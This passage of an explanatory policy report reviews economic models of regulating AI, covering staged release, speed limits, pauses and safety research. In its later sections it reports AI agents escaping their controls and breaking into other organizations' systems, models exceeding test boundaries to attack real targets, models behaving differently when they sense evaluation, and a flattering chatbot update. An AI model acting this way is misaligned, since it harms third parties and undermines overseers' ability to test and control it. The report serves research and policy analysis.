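which is about 0.49 in the example. The draft has a minus sign below the line, which would raise the cutoff to 0.90 and make a trial look worthwhile even when harm is very likely. For irreversible adoption, the draft's cutoff comes to 0.42, but a partial start pays only below about 0.375. Between those figures a planner who had already made a start would be right to expand it after a period without harm, but the plan as a whole loses money.

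The corrected figures narrow the case for learning from use but don't reverse it. They also show the value of reversibility. At a probability of 0.40, a plan that otherwise wouldn't be worth starting is worth 0.34 if AI can be withdrawn. In a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended finding ways to make adoption more reversible and running more small-scale experiments to identify harms while they can still be limited. His model supports the first proposal better than the second because the chance of finding harm in the model equals the level of adoption, so an experiment with 1 percent of users would find existing harm only 1 percent of the time. Small experiments are more useful than that if investigators choose the users well and watch them closely.

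Preparing to limit the damage, for example by improving cybersecurity, can partly replace learning from use. When adoption is reversible, learning adds *δμ*(*d* − *b*) to the return on each unit of early adoption. This amount is 0.72 in the main example, but it falls to 0.36 if preparations reduce the damage from 3 to 2, because finding out about the harm then prevents less of it.

### What a laboratory can find, and who pays for it

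These results depend heavily on the detection rate, which probably varies a lot from one harm to another. Gans argues that laboratory learning works when the process researchers study is the same one that operates outside the lab, as with drugs or building materials. It works less well when people change their behavior in response to the technology. For example, researchers can test whether a chatbot gives a student wrong answers, but they can't easily test what happens to schools once every student has one, since teachers will change their assignments and some students will stop trying while others learn more.

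Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may also be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools once they are established there, even if they turn out to harm learning. If both arguments are right, AI in schools belongs in the least favorable part of Gans's table, where people can discover the harm only through use and cannot undo it. An optimist should then introduce AI more slowly than its apparent benefits alone would justify. A strong pessimist should keep it out of schools, which means never learning whether that was a mistake.

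Neither model includes the cost of looking for harms before AI is used. Gans gives the laboratory a fixed detection rate and counts only the time that testing takes. In the main example, with a detection rate of one half, research that costs more than 0.18 isn't worth buying. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the odds of disaster fall every year by themselves. But if nobody looks for harm, the detection rate is zero, and a planner who waits ends up with nothing, just like one who rejects AI at the outset. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's study, makes the same point about calls for a pause. How much safety research a pause would produce is a separate question.

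Learning whether a product is harmful also depends on someone wanting to find out. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) point out in *Regulation and responsible innovation* that neither model lets firms or regulators decide how much to investigate. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. More investigation makes the public more likely to learn about the harm, but makes the product less likely to succeed. A regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market.

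They find that rules that lead the regulator to make efficient decisions also remove the firm's reason to investigate. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a firm that uncovers harm only exposes itself to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown. A firm could avoid the ban by establishing how harmful its product is, but the fine would then take all its profit. Rules that get firms to investigate have to distort the regulator's decisions, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large.

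Figueroa and colleagues had in mind products that nobody can easily modify, such as asbestos. This assumption fits AI less well, because a developer that finds a fault can often retrain the model and sell a better one. Even so, companies do neglect to investigate risks. The researchers cite OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them and later disbanded the team. In their model, competition makes each firm investigate less, for fear of falling behind, but the total amount of investigation may rise because more firms are doing it.

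Learning from use has a similar problem. As with the first synthetic fuel plants, early adopters bear the burden of producing information that everyone can use, so people who understand the value of waiting may leave the experiment to others. Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, study adoption by consumers who think ahead in this way. Gans's model has a single planner, but he expects the same problem to arise between countries and lead to too little experimentation.

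### When the trial is the catastrophe

Learning from use is worthwhile in Gans's model because the planner can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. The harm causes a loss of 3 in the first period, but the second period is no worse than if AI had never existed. Nobody could withdraw an AI system that had killed most people or taken control of the means of stopping it, so nobody could use the information it provided.

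Suppose instead that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in its first period of use, with a loss equal to 3,000 periods of benefit. The expected loss is then 3 periods of benefit, while two periods of use yield at most 1.9 after discounting, so the trial isn't worth running. Only information from before the trial can help, because there is no later decision that bad news from the trial could change.

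Gans does not apply his argument to such cases. He writes that the recent push for regulation concerns harms with precedents in computing and the internet, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He associates catastrophic harm mainly with a future artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He also leaves out the concentration of economic and political power, because he doubts that any experiment, in a laboratory or a market, would show what to do about it. His conclusion that a pause "is not necessarily a cautious approach" therefore applies to harms that society can survive and correct.

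Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration has a similar but less obvious limit. They chose the 20 percent probability by doubling an estimate of about 10 percent for existential risk from a survey of AI experts. But the damage in their illustration never exceeds five times a sector's output, which is far less than extinction, so their figures of 40 to 60 years are not a timetable for systems that might cause it.

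*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses two cases in which physicists had to assess a risk by calculation because a trial could itself have caused the catastrophe. Some scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and there was concern that particle colliders might create a dangerous form of matter. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly considered a chance of up to about three in a million acceptable, although that figure seems to have had no sound basis. One group studying the collider risk described its results as reassuring but withdrew the description after criticism. These cases show that a danger can be assessed beforehand, but that it can be hard to tell how good the assessment is. The physicists also had well-tested theories to calculate from, and nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced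 AI systems will behave.

An action can also trigger harm before anyone notices. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies a planner who may trigger a catastrophe by crossing an unknown threshold, but who sees it only after an unpredictable delay. Its example is the Greenland ice sheet, which past warming may already have made certain to melt. The paper defines the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier experiments have already triggered the catastrophe. This probability falls over time if no catastrophe appears and the planner stops experimenting, but each new experiment raises it. A period without visible harm is therefore weak evidence of safety if most of the expansion was recent, as it has been with AI.

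Liski and Salanié find that the planner's best response to a large legacy depends on how much holding back would reduce the damage. If it would do little, the planner should experiment more and enjoy the benefits while they last. Otherwise, the planner should retreat, wait for the legacy to shrink, and perhaps resume later.

A delay of this kind can overturn the main result of the worked example. With reversible adoption and a 0.4 probability of harm, the value of trying AI falls from 0.34 to −0.02 if even full adoption reveals existing harm only half the time within the first period. Gans suggests that a trial needs only to resolve enough uncertainty for the planner to continue if no harm appears. This trial meets that condition, since the probability of harm falls to 0.25 when none appears, but its value is still negative.

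Waiting for a laboratory test with the same detection rate as use is worth 0.18, because it provides the same information without exposing anyone in the meantime. Laboratories may miss slow harms too, so the choice depends on the difference between the two detection rates. In this example, use becomes the better way to learn only if it reveals existing harm about 28 percentage points more often than the laboratory does.

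## Staged release and limits on speed

If laboratory tests miss too much and a full release is too dangerous, a government can let a limited number of people use an AI system first. Gans's planner could choose how many. In practice, a company controls the release, and it has its own interests and opinion of the risk. Economists have proposed two-stage approval and a speed limit for this situation. Both rules cap the use of a technology directly, although economists usually prefer to tax harmful activities.

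### Release, test or withdraw

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models one developer and a population over two periods. The AI system benefits the people who use it, but each user also harms everyone else, for example by making fraud easier. Nobody knows how large this harm is. The developer is more optimistic about it than the regulator, who can't tell how optimistic the developer is.

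In the first stage of a two-stage release rule, the regulator compares the benefit to a user with the harm it expects that user to cause. If the benefit is larger, the developer may release the system to everyone. Otherwise, the developer may only run a beta test, releasing it to a limited number of people. In the second stage, the regulator repeats the comparison using the test results, and either allows general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

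The best size for the test depends on how much a small test can reveal. In the model, a test on *n* people has a chance of (*n*/*κ*)^*α* of producing information about the harm, where *κ* (kappa) is the number of users at which information becomes certain and *α* (alpha) is between 0 and 1. The smaller *α* is, the more likely a small test is to produce information. If *κ* is the whole population and *α* is one half, a test on 1 percent of people has a 10 percent chance of producing information. In Gans's model the chance would be 1 percent.

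An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the system is worth 1 to each user in each period, and the regulator thinks the harm per user is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5. The average harm is 1.5, so full release would lose 0.5 per person in each period. If a test reveals that the harm is mild, general release gains 0.5 per person in the second period. In every other case the regulator withdraws the system. Information is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per person, and a test on a share *x* of the population is worth

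0.25√*x* − 0.5*x*.

The first term is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the information. The second is the expected loss from exposing people during the test. The best share to test is 6.25 percent of the population, which gives a one-in-four chance of success and a value of 0.03 per person. If a test on a tenth of the population were certain to succeed, the value would be 0.20 per person. But if the chance of success were proportional to the number of users, as in Gans's model, a test of any size would lose more than it gained.

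### Why taxes fail

The usual economic remedy for harm to other people is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it causes and so gives it a reason to weigh that harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the tax works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk.

Suppose instead that the developer in the example thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the harm is mild. If it has to pay for any harm, it expects to pay 0.7 per user. It can charge each user 1, so it releases the system to everyone immediately, and the regulator expects society to lose 0.5 per person before the severity of the harm is known.

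The regulator could instead charge 1.5 per user in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer would then lose 0.5 on each test user and would have no reason to release the system to everyone. But the developer is more confident than the regulator that the test will lead to a general release, so it would accept the loss on a larger test, covering 20 percent of the population. A further charge could correct this, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and the developer could reduce that charge by pretending to be more worried than it was.

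The table gives the results for the example, using the regulator's beliefs. It assumes that the developer suffers none of the harm and that everyone agrees about the harm once a test reveals it.

| Policy | Share of people using the system in the first period | Expected value per person |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100% | −1.00 |
| Developer pays for actual harm | 100% | −0.25 |
| Developer pays in advance for expected harm | 20% | 0.01 |
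| Regulator caps the test and then decides | 6.25% | 0.03 |

The cap works because every developer in the model wants to sell as many licenses as it can, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. Its advantage over the advance charge is small here. That advantage would disappear if a test on a tenth of the population were certain to succeed, because a developer who paid the charge would also stop at a tenth. Making developers pay for actual harm would still fail, and it is even weaker against catastrophes because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

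The rule depends on being able to withdraw the system. For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend deciding once, allowing systems with a positive expected value and forbidding the others. This ignores that a regulator who can't shrink a trial can still refuse to expand it. In the example, an irreversible trial on 1.4 percent of the population is worth about 0.015, roughly half the value of the best reversible trial. Deciding once is also too permissive for systems that look only slightly beneficial, which Gans's optimists would introduce gradually.

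Regulators already use similar arrangements. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test financial products on limited numbers of customers, in what it called a regulatory sandbox. More than 50 regulators have since done the same, and the European Union's AI Act provides for sandboxes too.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

A regulator may also have no idea how quickly a company will discover harm, or whether it will discover it at all. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, looked for policies that would still work reasonably well in the worst case. They identify the danger of "weak optimism", in which a company expands, sees nothing bad happen, and becomes slightly more confident. Under a tax that rises steadily with the scale of the technology, its confidence can grow just fast enough for it to keep expanding, even though a regulator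 with the same information would want it to stop. Society's losses under such a tax have no limit in the worst case.

Their solution is a fixed fee and a hard quota. Below the quota, the company pays nothing extra for going further, so the fee does not distort its decision to stop if it finds a problem. At the quota it must stop, however confident it has become. If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the quota according to its own beliefs, not the company's.

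Koh and Sanguanmoo's newer model, in *Technology Speed Limits*, adds the passage of time. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period, such as a number of users or a stage of development, and the company may choose any scale up to that maximum. In the next period, the regulator raises the maximum or leaves it unchanged, depending on what people have learned from use and from waiting. It never lowers the maximum, because expansion is irreversible in the model.

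To set the limit, the regulator works out what scale it would choose if it ran the company itself and had only public information. In Gans's example of irreversible adoption, the best starting level was 0.46 when the probability of harm was 0.35, so the speed limit would be 0.46 in the first period. In the second period, it would rise to 1 if no harm appeared and stay at 0.46 if it did.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across everything the company might privately learn. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than the scale it would have chosen itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof shows that private knowledge never makes the result worse. The company might stay below the limit because it has learned something worrying, or because it expects to learn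 more soon. In the model, the company is at least as willing to take risks as society is, so when it prefers to hold back, society is better off too.

This guarantee can have significant drawbacks. A company that privately discovers its system is safe still has to wait for public evidence. A regulator that knew more about how the company learns might get better results on average from a different policy.

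The second proof concerns whether the regulator will keep to its limits, which matters because a company that expects the government to abandon them will plan accordingly. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator never has an alternative that would be at least as good in every case and better in some. They show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that also gives the best worst-case guarantee. The limit at each date is already the scale the regulator would choose on the evidence it has, so the regulator gains nothing by changing it. This result applies to a regulator that wants only what is best for society, but a real one may yield to lobbying or be replaced after an election.

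### What the proofs assume

Both rules assume a single developer. If there are several, each can stay within its own limit while total use exceeds what the regulator would have allowed, and a foreign competitor may face no limit. The speed limit model also assumes that more of the technology is either always better or always worse, so it doesn't cover a system that is useful when a million people use it but dangerous when a billion do.

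The regulator must also be able to observe the technology's scale. Counting customers is fairly easy, but AI can do harm before it has any customers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an account of the past year by campaigners against superhuman AI, reports that AI agents began escaping their controls inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. A limit on the number of customers would not have covered those agents, so it would need to include a developer's internal use.

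A limit could also apply to training. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, after incidents of this kind; those limits were voluntary.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where a limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. In a version of their paper dated June 2, 2026, they judged that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued growth had taught people a great deal. The break-ins at other companies the following month show how quickly a judgment based on the absence of harm can go out of date, though they do not prove that a pause in 2023 would have been right.

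### How much tests before release reveal

Under both rules, the regulator needs evidence good enough to change its decision. The best public record of what tests can show comes from Anthropic's reports on its own models and from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on July 15. The part on misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions, argues that the models were unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that Anthropic had missed.

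Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training. They judged that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

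The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues give a regulator some reason to allow the models they reviewed, but little reason to allow the next ones. If a model is safe because it is weak, its safety is little evidence that a stronger one will be safe. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

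The evidence also goes out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours the task would take a skilled human. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it nearly doubled between July 15 and October 20, when the misalignment review was published.

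Some of the reassurance has come from watching models in use. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, partly because of METR's own testing and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field since its release. Learning this way was safe only because the model turned out to be too weak to do what people feared.

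Tests may also reveal a change too late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rule that imposed restrictions at that threshold might have failed to restrict the models.

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone sees the result of a test, but the most useful evidence can be secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A regulator could demand to see such evidence, but outside experts would find it hard to check the regulator's judgment.

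### Models that notice the test

Test results are less informative if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated 34 percent of the time. When the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

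Anthropic's figures also suggest that awareness of tests is increasing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43 percent of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to something it chose to do, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how the belief had changed the model's behavior, which a regulator would need to know. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) describes Chinese models going from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

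Models can also look worse in tests than they are in use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results considerably. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

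A regulator therefore can't correct for the problem by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than it looks. False alarms can destroy the value of a test just as missed harms can. In Gans's example, waiting for a laboratory that detects half of existing harms is worth 0.18. If the laboratory also wrongly flagged a third of harmless systems as harmful, waiting would be worth nothing.

No one knows how often real tests miss harm or raise false alarms. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies may simply have trained their models to do well on the tests.

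### Tests that reach the outside world

One advantage of laboratory learning in Gans's model is that it exposes nobody to harm, but several tests in 2026 did expose people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was real. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked.

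In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default.

These failures did produce information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the institute's test as a simulation and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important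 evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Researchers could learn much of this in a simulation, but they looked for it only after a test had affected real people.

### Which releases a company can take back

A trial's usefulness also depends on whether anyone can act on the result. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) distinguishes cheap, reversible "patches" to AI products from "pivots", such as a new underlying model, which are expensive and harder to reverse.

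On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a patch to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began restoring the previous version three days later. OpenAI later said that its usual tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

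General use revealed the problem within days, and the company could act on it because it had kept the old version. Learning from use works best in cases like this, although restoring the old version did not undo any bad advice the new one had given. The case also suggests that small trials can be less informative than Guerreiro and colleagues hope, because the trial users enjoyed what they were asked to judge and their approval hid the fault.

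On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The models returned on July 1. The episode showed that a government can withdraw a model that runs on a company's own servers. But because the public wasn't using the models during those 19 days, the withdrawal couldn't produce any evidence from use about whether they were dangerous. It only delayed learning about that, except for whatever someone learned by testing the models in the meantime. It also deprived customers of any benefits the models would have given them.

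Anthropic restricted access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos, from the start. Under Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, selected organizations could use Mythos before any wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the project as a real example of the beta testing they model. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe it as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis, since Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. These are different reasons for delay. A beta test is worthwhile only if its results could change the release decision, whereas time to repair software is valuable even if nobody learns anything new about the model.

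Glasswing did produce information, particularly about flaws in widely used software. It could reveal less about misuse, because the participants wanted to protect their systems rather than attack them as criminals would. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also lists holding back Mythos among the safety measures that cost the company commercially.

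Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up the option to withdraw the model. Publication can produce a great deal of information, since anyone can then study the model, but nobody can recall the copies, whatever they learn. In Gans's example with a 0.40 probability of harm, full adoption was worth 0.34 if the planner could reverse it and −0.38 if not. A company that runs a model on its own servers is closer to the first case, and one that publishes the weights is closer to the second. The figures don't include the benefits of open publication, such as independent research and lower prices.

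Both kinds of cap also fail once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then copy the model and run it privately, so a regulator can't limit a test to 6 percent of the population, or even count the users. Any speed limit has to apply before publication, for example by restricting how capable a model can be when its developer publishes the weights.

A developer can still keep the option open for a while by running the model on its own servers first and publishing the weights only if no serious harm appears. But this trial doesn't reproduce the conditions after publication, when people with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and the company can no longer monitor their use, block dangerous requests or suspend accounts. To learn what publication would do, testers would also have to study the model with its safeguards removed, as in the tests that reached the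 outside world.

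## What a pause buys when safety research must do the learning

A limit on the speed of AI development gains time, which someone must then use to learn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two of work on preventing misalignment could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023: "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models.

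The effect of a pause depends on safety productivity, or how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard. Nobody has measured it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what a regulator could promise without knowing its value.

The main numbers in Gan's example come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The numbers are judgments rather than measurements, as are the results Gan calculates from them.

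### Danger from standing still and from moving forward

Gan follows an AI developer from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months.

At full speed, the developer gives 45 percent of its computing power, or compute, to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months, and better models also speed up the research that produces their successors. Progress therefore starts slowly but speeds up so much that the developer covers the second half of the distance in the last three months.

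The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan distinguishes two sources. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it continues for as long as the model exists. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion:

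hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. In the main version, knowledge gained from an early model protects equally well against later ones, so a month of research lowers all later hazards.

Hazards add up over time. If *H* is the total hazard, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The AI Futures Project's example has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386.

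### What stopping does by itself

Suppose a developer pauses for a year and learns nothing. State hazard continues during that year because the current model still exists. Step hazard falls to zero, but it returns in full when development resumes because the developer still has to take the same steps. If nothing else has changed, the pause has only added a year of exposure to state hazard.

In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during a pause. A developer that pauses for a year at the first milestone resumes with four times as much compute and passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. Its early model has a low hazard, so the year of waiting adds only 0.028 to the total hazard, while the faster finish removes 0.20. Even without any learning from safety research, this pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but one that began after month 12.8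 would raise it.

This small benefit depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. Developers who rush through several advances may understand each one less well, and then catching up quickly could do more harm than good. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that international agreements could leave a large stock of idle compute, which could lead to very rapid progress if the agreements collapsed.

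The benefit is much larger when the developer uses the pause for research. The table compares five rules, including versions of the four that the AI Futures Project proposes. Gan adjusts each rule so that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. Each figure is the reduction in risk from 75 percent, in percentage points, and a minus sign means the risk rises.

| Rule | Safety productivity as assumed | A quarter of that |
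|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Cap on the monthly hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 |
| Only older models may assist AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 |

The two pauses are equally long, but the one with safety research achieves more than four times as much. The pause without it achieves as much as 12 points only because Gan assumes that developers get half of normal safety learning from studying the models their customers use, which needs no dedicated compute.

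The poor result for the hazard cap is surprising, since the AI Futures Project considers it the ideal rule if regulators can carry it out well. The cap does poorly because Gan's developer works at full speed until it reaches the cap and only then slows down to do more safety research. By then its model is already dangerous, and every additional month adds state hazard. A developer can meet the same cap with far less risk by doing the research earlier.

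### A ceiling and a deadline

A government that limits danger may also want to limit delay, so that a rival country does not overtake it. Gan asks when a government can promise both. In the example, the ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so development can last at most 30 months.

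Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would arrive after 11 days on average. This hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so the developer has to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

At the usual 5 percent of compute, safety research halves the hazard about every eight months. Giving it all the compute, 20 times as much, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no compute and the other half grows with the square root of compute (0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.74). At this maximum rate, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all 5.8 halvings take about 17 months.

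If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the learning takes 17 months, which fits within 30. If research is only 0.57 times as productive, the same learning takes the full 30 months, and at any lower productivity no rule can fulfil both promises. The real threshold is higher than 0.57, because this calculation assumes the developer spends every month and every chip on safety research, which would leave nothing for building the final model.

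The productivity these fractions refer to is itself a guess. The AI Futures Project supposed that a good system of risk caps could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that improvement as the result of a 12-month pause and calculated that, to achieve it, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the probability fell only to 60 percent, the same calculation would give 3.6 percent.

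Many people also think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimate was between 5 and 10 percent. A lower estimate doesn't change the 0.57 if the ceiling falls in proportion, but it weakens the case for accepting so much delay.

### Learning first

Gan's method for keeping both promises is to do the safety research first. For 12 months, the developer stops advancing and puts all its compute into safety. Then it does the development it would have done at full speed, exactly a year late. Because compute has quadrupled, this takes one eighth of the developer's compute instead of one half. The remaining seven eighths go to more safety research.

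The plan works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because of step hazard. When the developer advances at full pace, the final step is as dangerous as the final model, so the combined hazard doubles and must be halved one more time. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot say whether any rule would work.

If productivity is 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent with learning first and, by Gan's formulas, about 88 percent at full speed. At the higher productivity Gan assumes, the probabilities are 2 percent and 75 percent. Gan compares the 8 percent with the 75 percent, although the two figures are for different levels of productivity.

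These figures are low partly because the developer that learns first reaches the ceiling only at the very end of the 30 months, if at all. A developer that stayed at the ceiling throughout would run a 77 percent risk.

The loss falls on customers, who get nothing for 30 months and, over five years, lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have had. The five-year loss is small because AI services become much more valuable towards the end of that period. Gan does not address how a company would survive two and a half years without customers while paying for a growing supply of chips.

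If better evidence let a regulator rule out safety productivity below the assumed value, the plan would need only 7.5 months of pure safety research. The developer could then give 39 percent of its compute to customers, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, though the two-year loss would still be about 50 percent. This plan has a smaller safety margin, so it leaves an 8 percent risk, compared with 2 percent under the stricter plan.

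All this depends on early safety knowledge remaining useful as models become more capable. Transfer loss is the share that stops applying. If transfer loss is half between the first milestone and the last, learning first requires 1.07 times the assumed productivity, so it fails in Gan's scenario.

### Whether to learn early or late

Gan also works out the best time for a pause. For a short pause, after which the developer continues as it would have done, the hazard that each month saves is

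*mA* − *w*,

where *A* is the total hazard still ahead, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and *w* is the state hazard of the model that exists during the pause. At the first milestone, with the usual 5 percent of compute in safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It falls to zero just before month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

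Research done later may be more productive each month because it can use stronger models, and the knowledge it produces has less time to go out of date. But the developer has to get through the earlier dangers without that knowledge. The table shows how these effects balance in Gan's scenario for a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety.

| Research productivity at the end | Knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
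|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where research improves and early knowledge would also have faded. Even there it gains only about three points, partly because an immediate pause already removes most of the risk. If productivity rose tenfold and no knowledge faded, Gan's formula would put the best start at around month 6, and waiting until then would gain a little over one point.

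Gan's numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project, but the project argues that slowing down matters most late, when smarter AI systems can help with the safety research. Amodei's comparison with bacteria also implies that research becomes more productive as models become more capable. The table suggests that higher productivity alone is not enough to justify waiting. Someone who favors a late pause also needs to show that early findings will not carry over to later models, or that developers can hold a very capable model safely while they study it.

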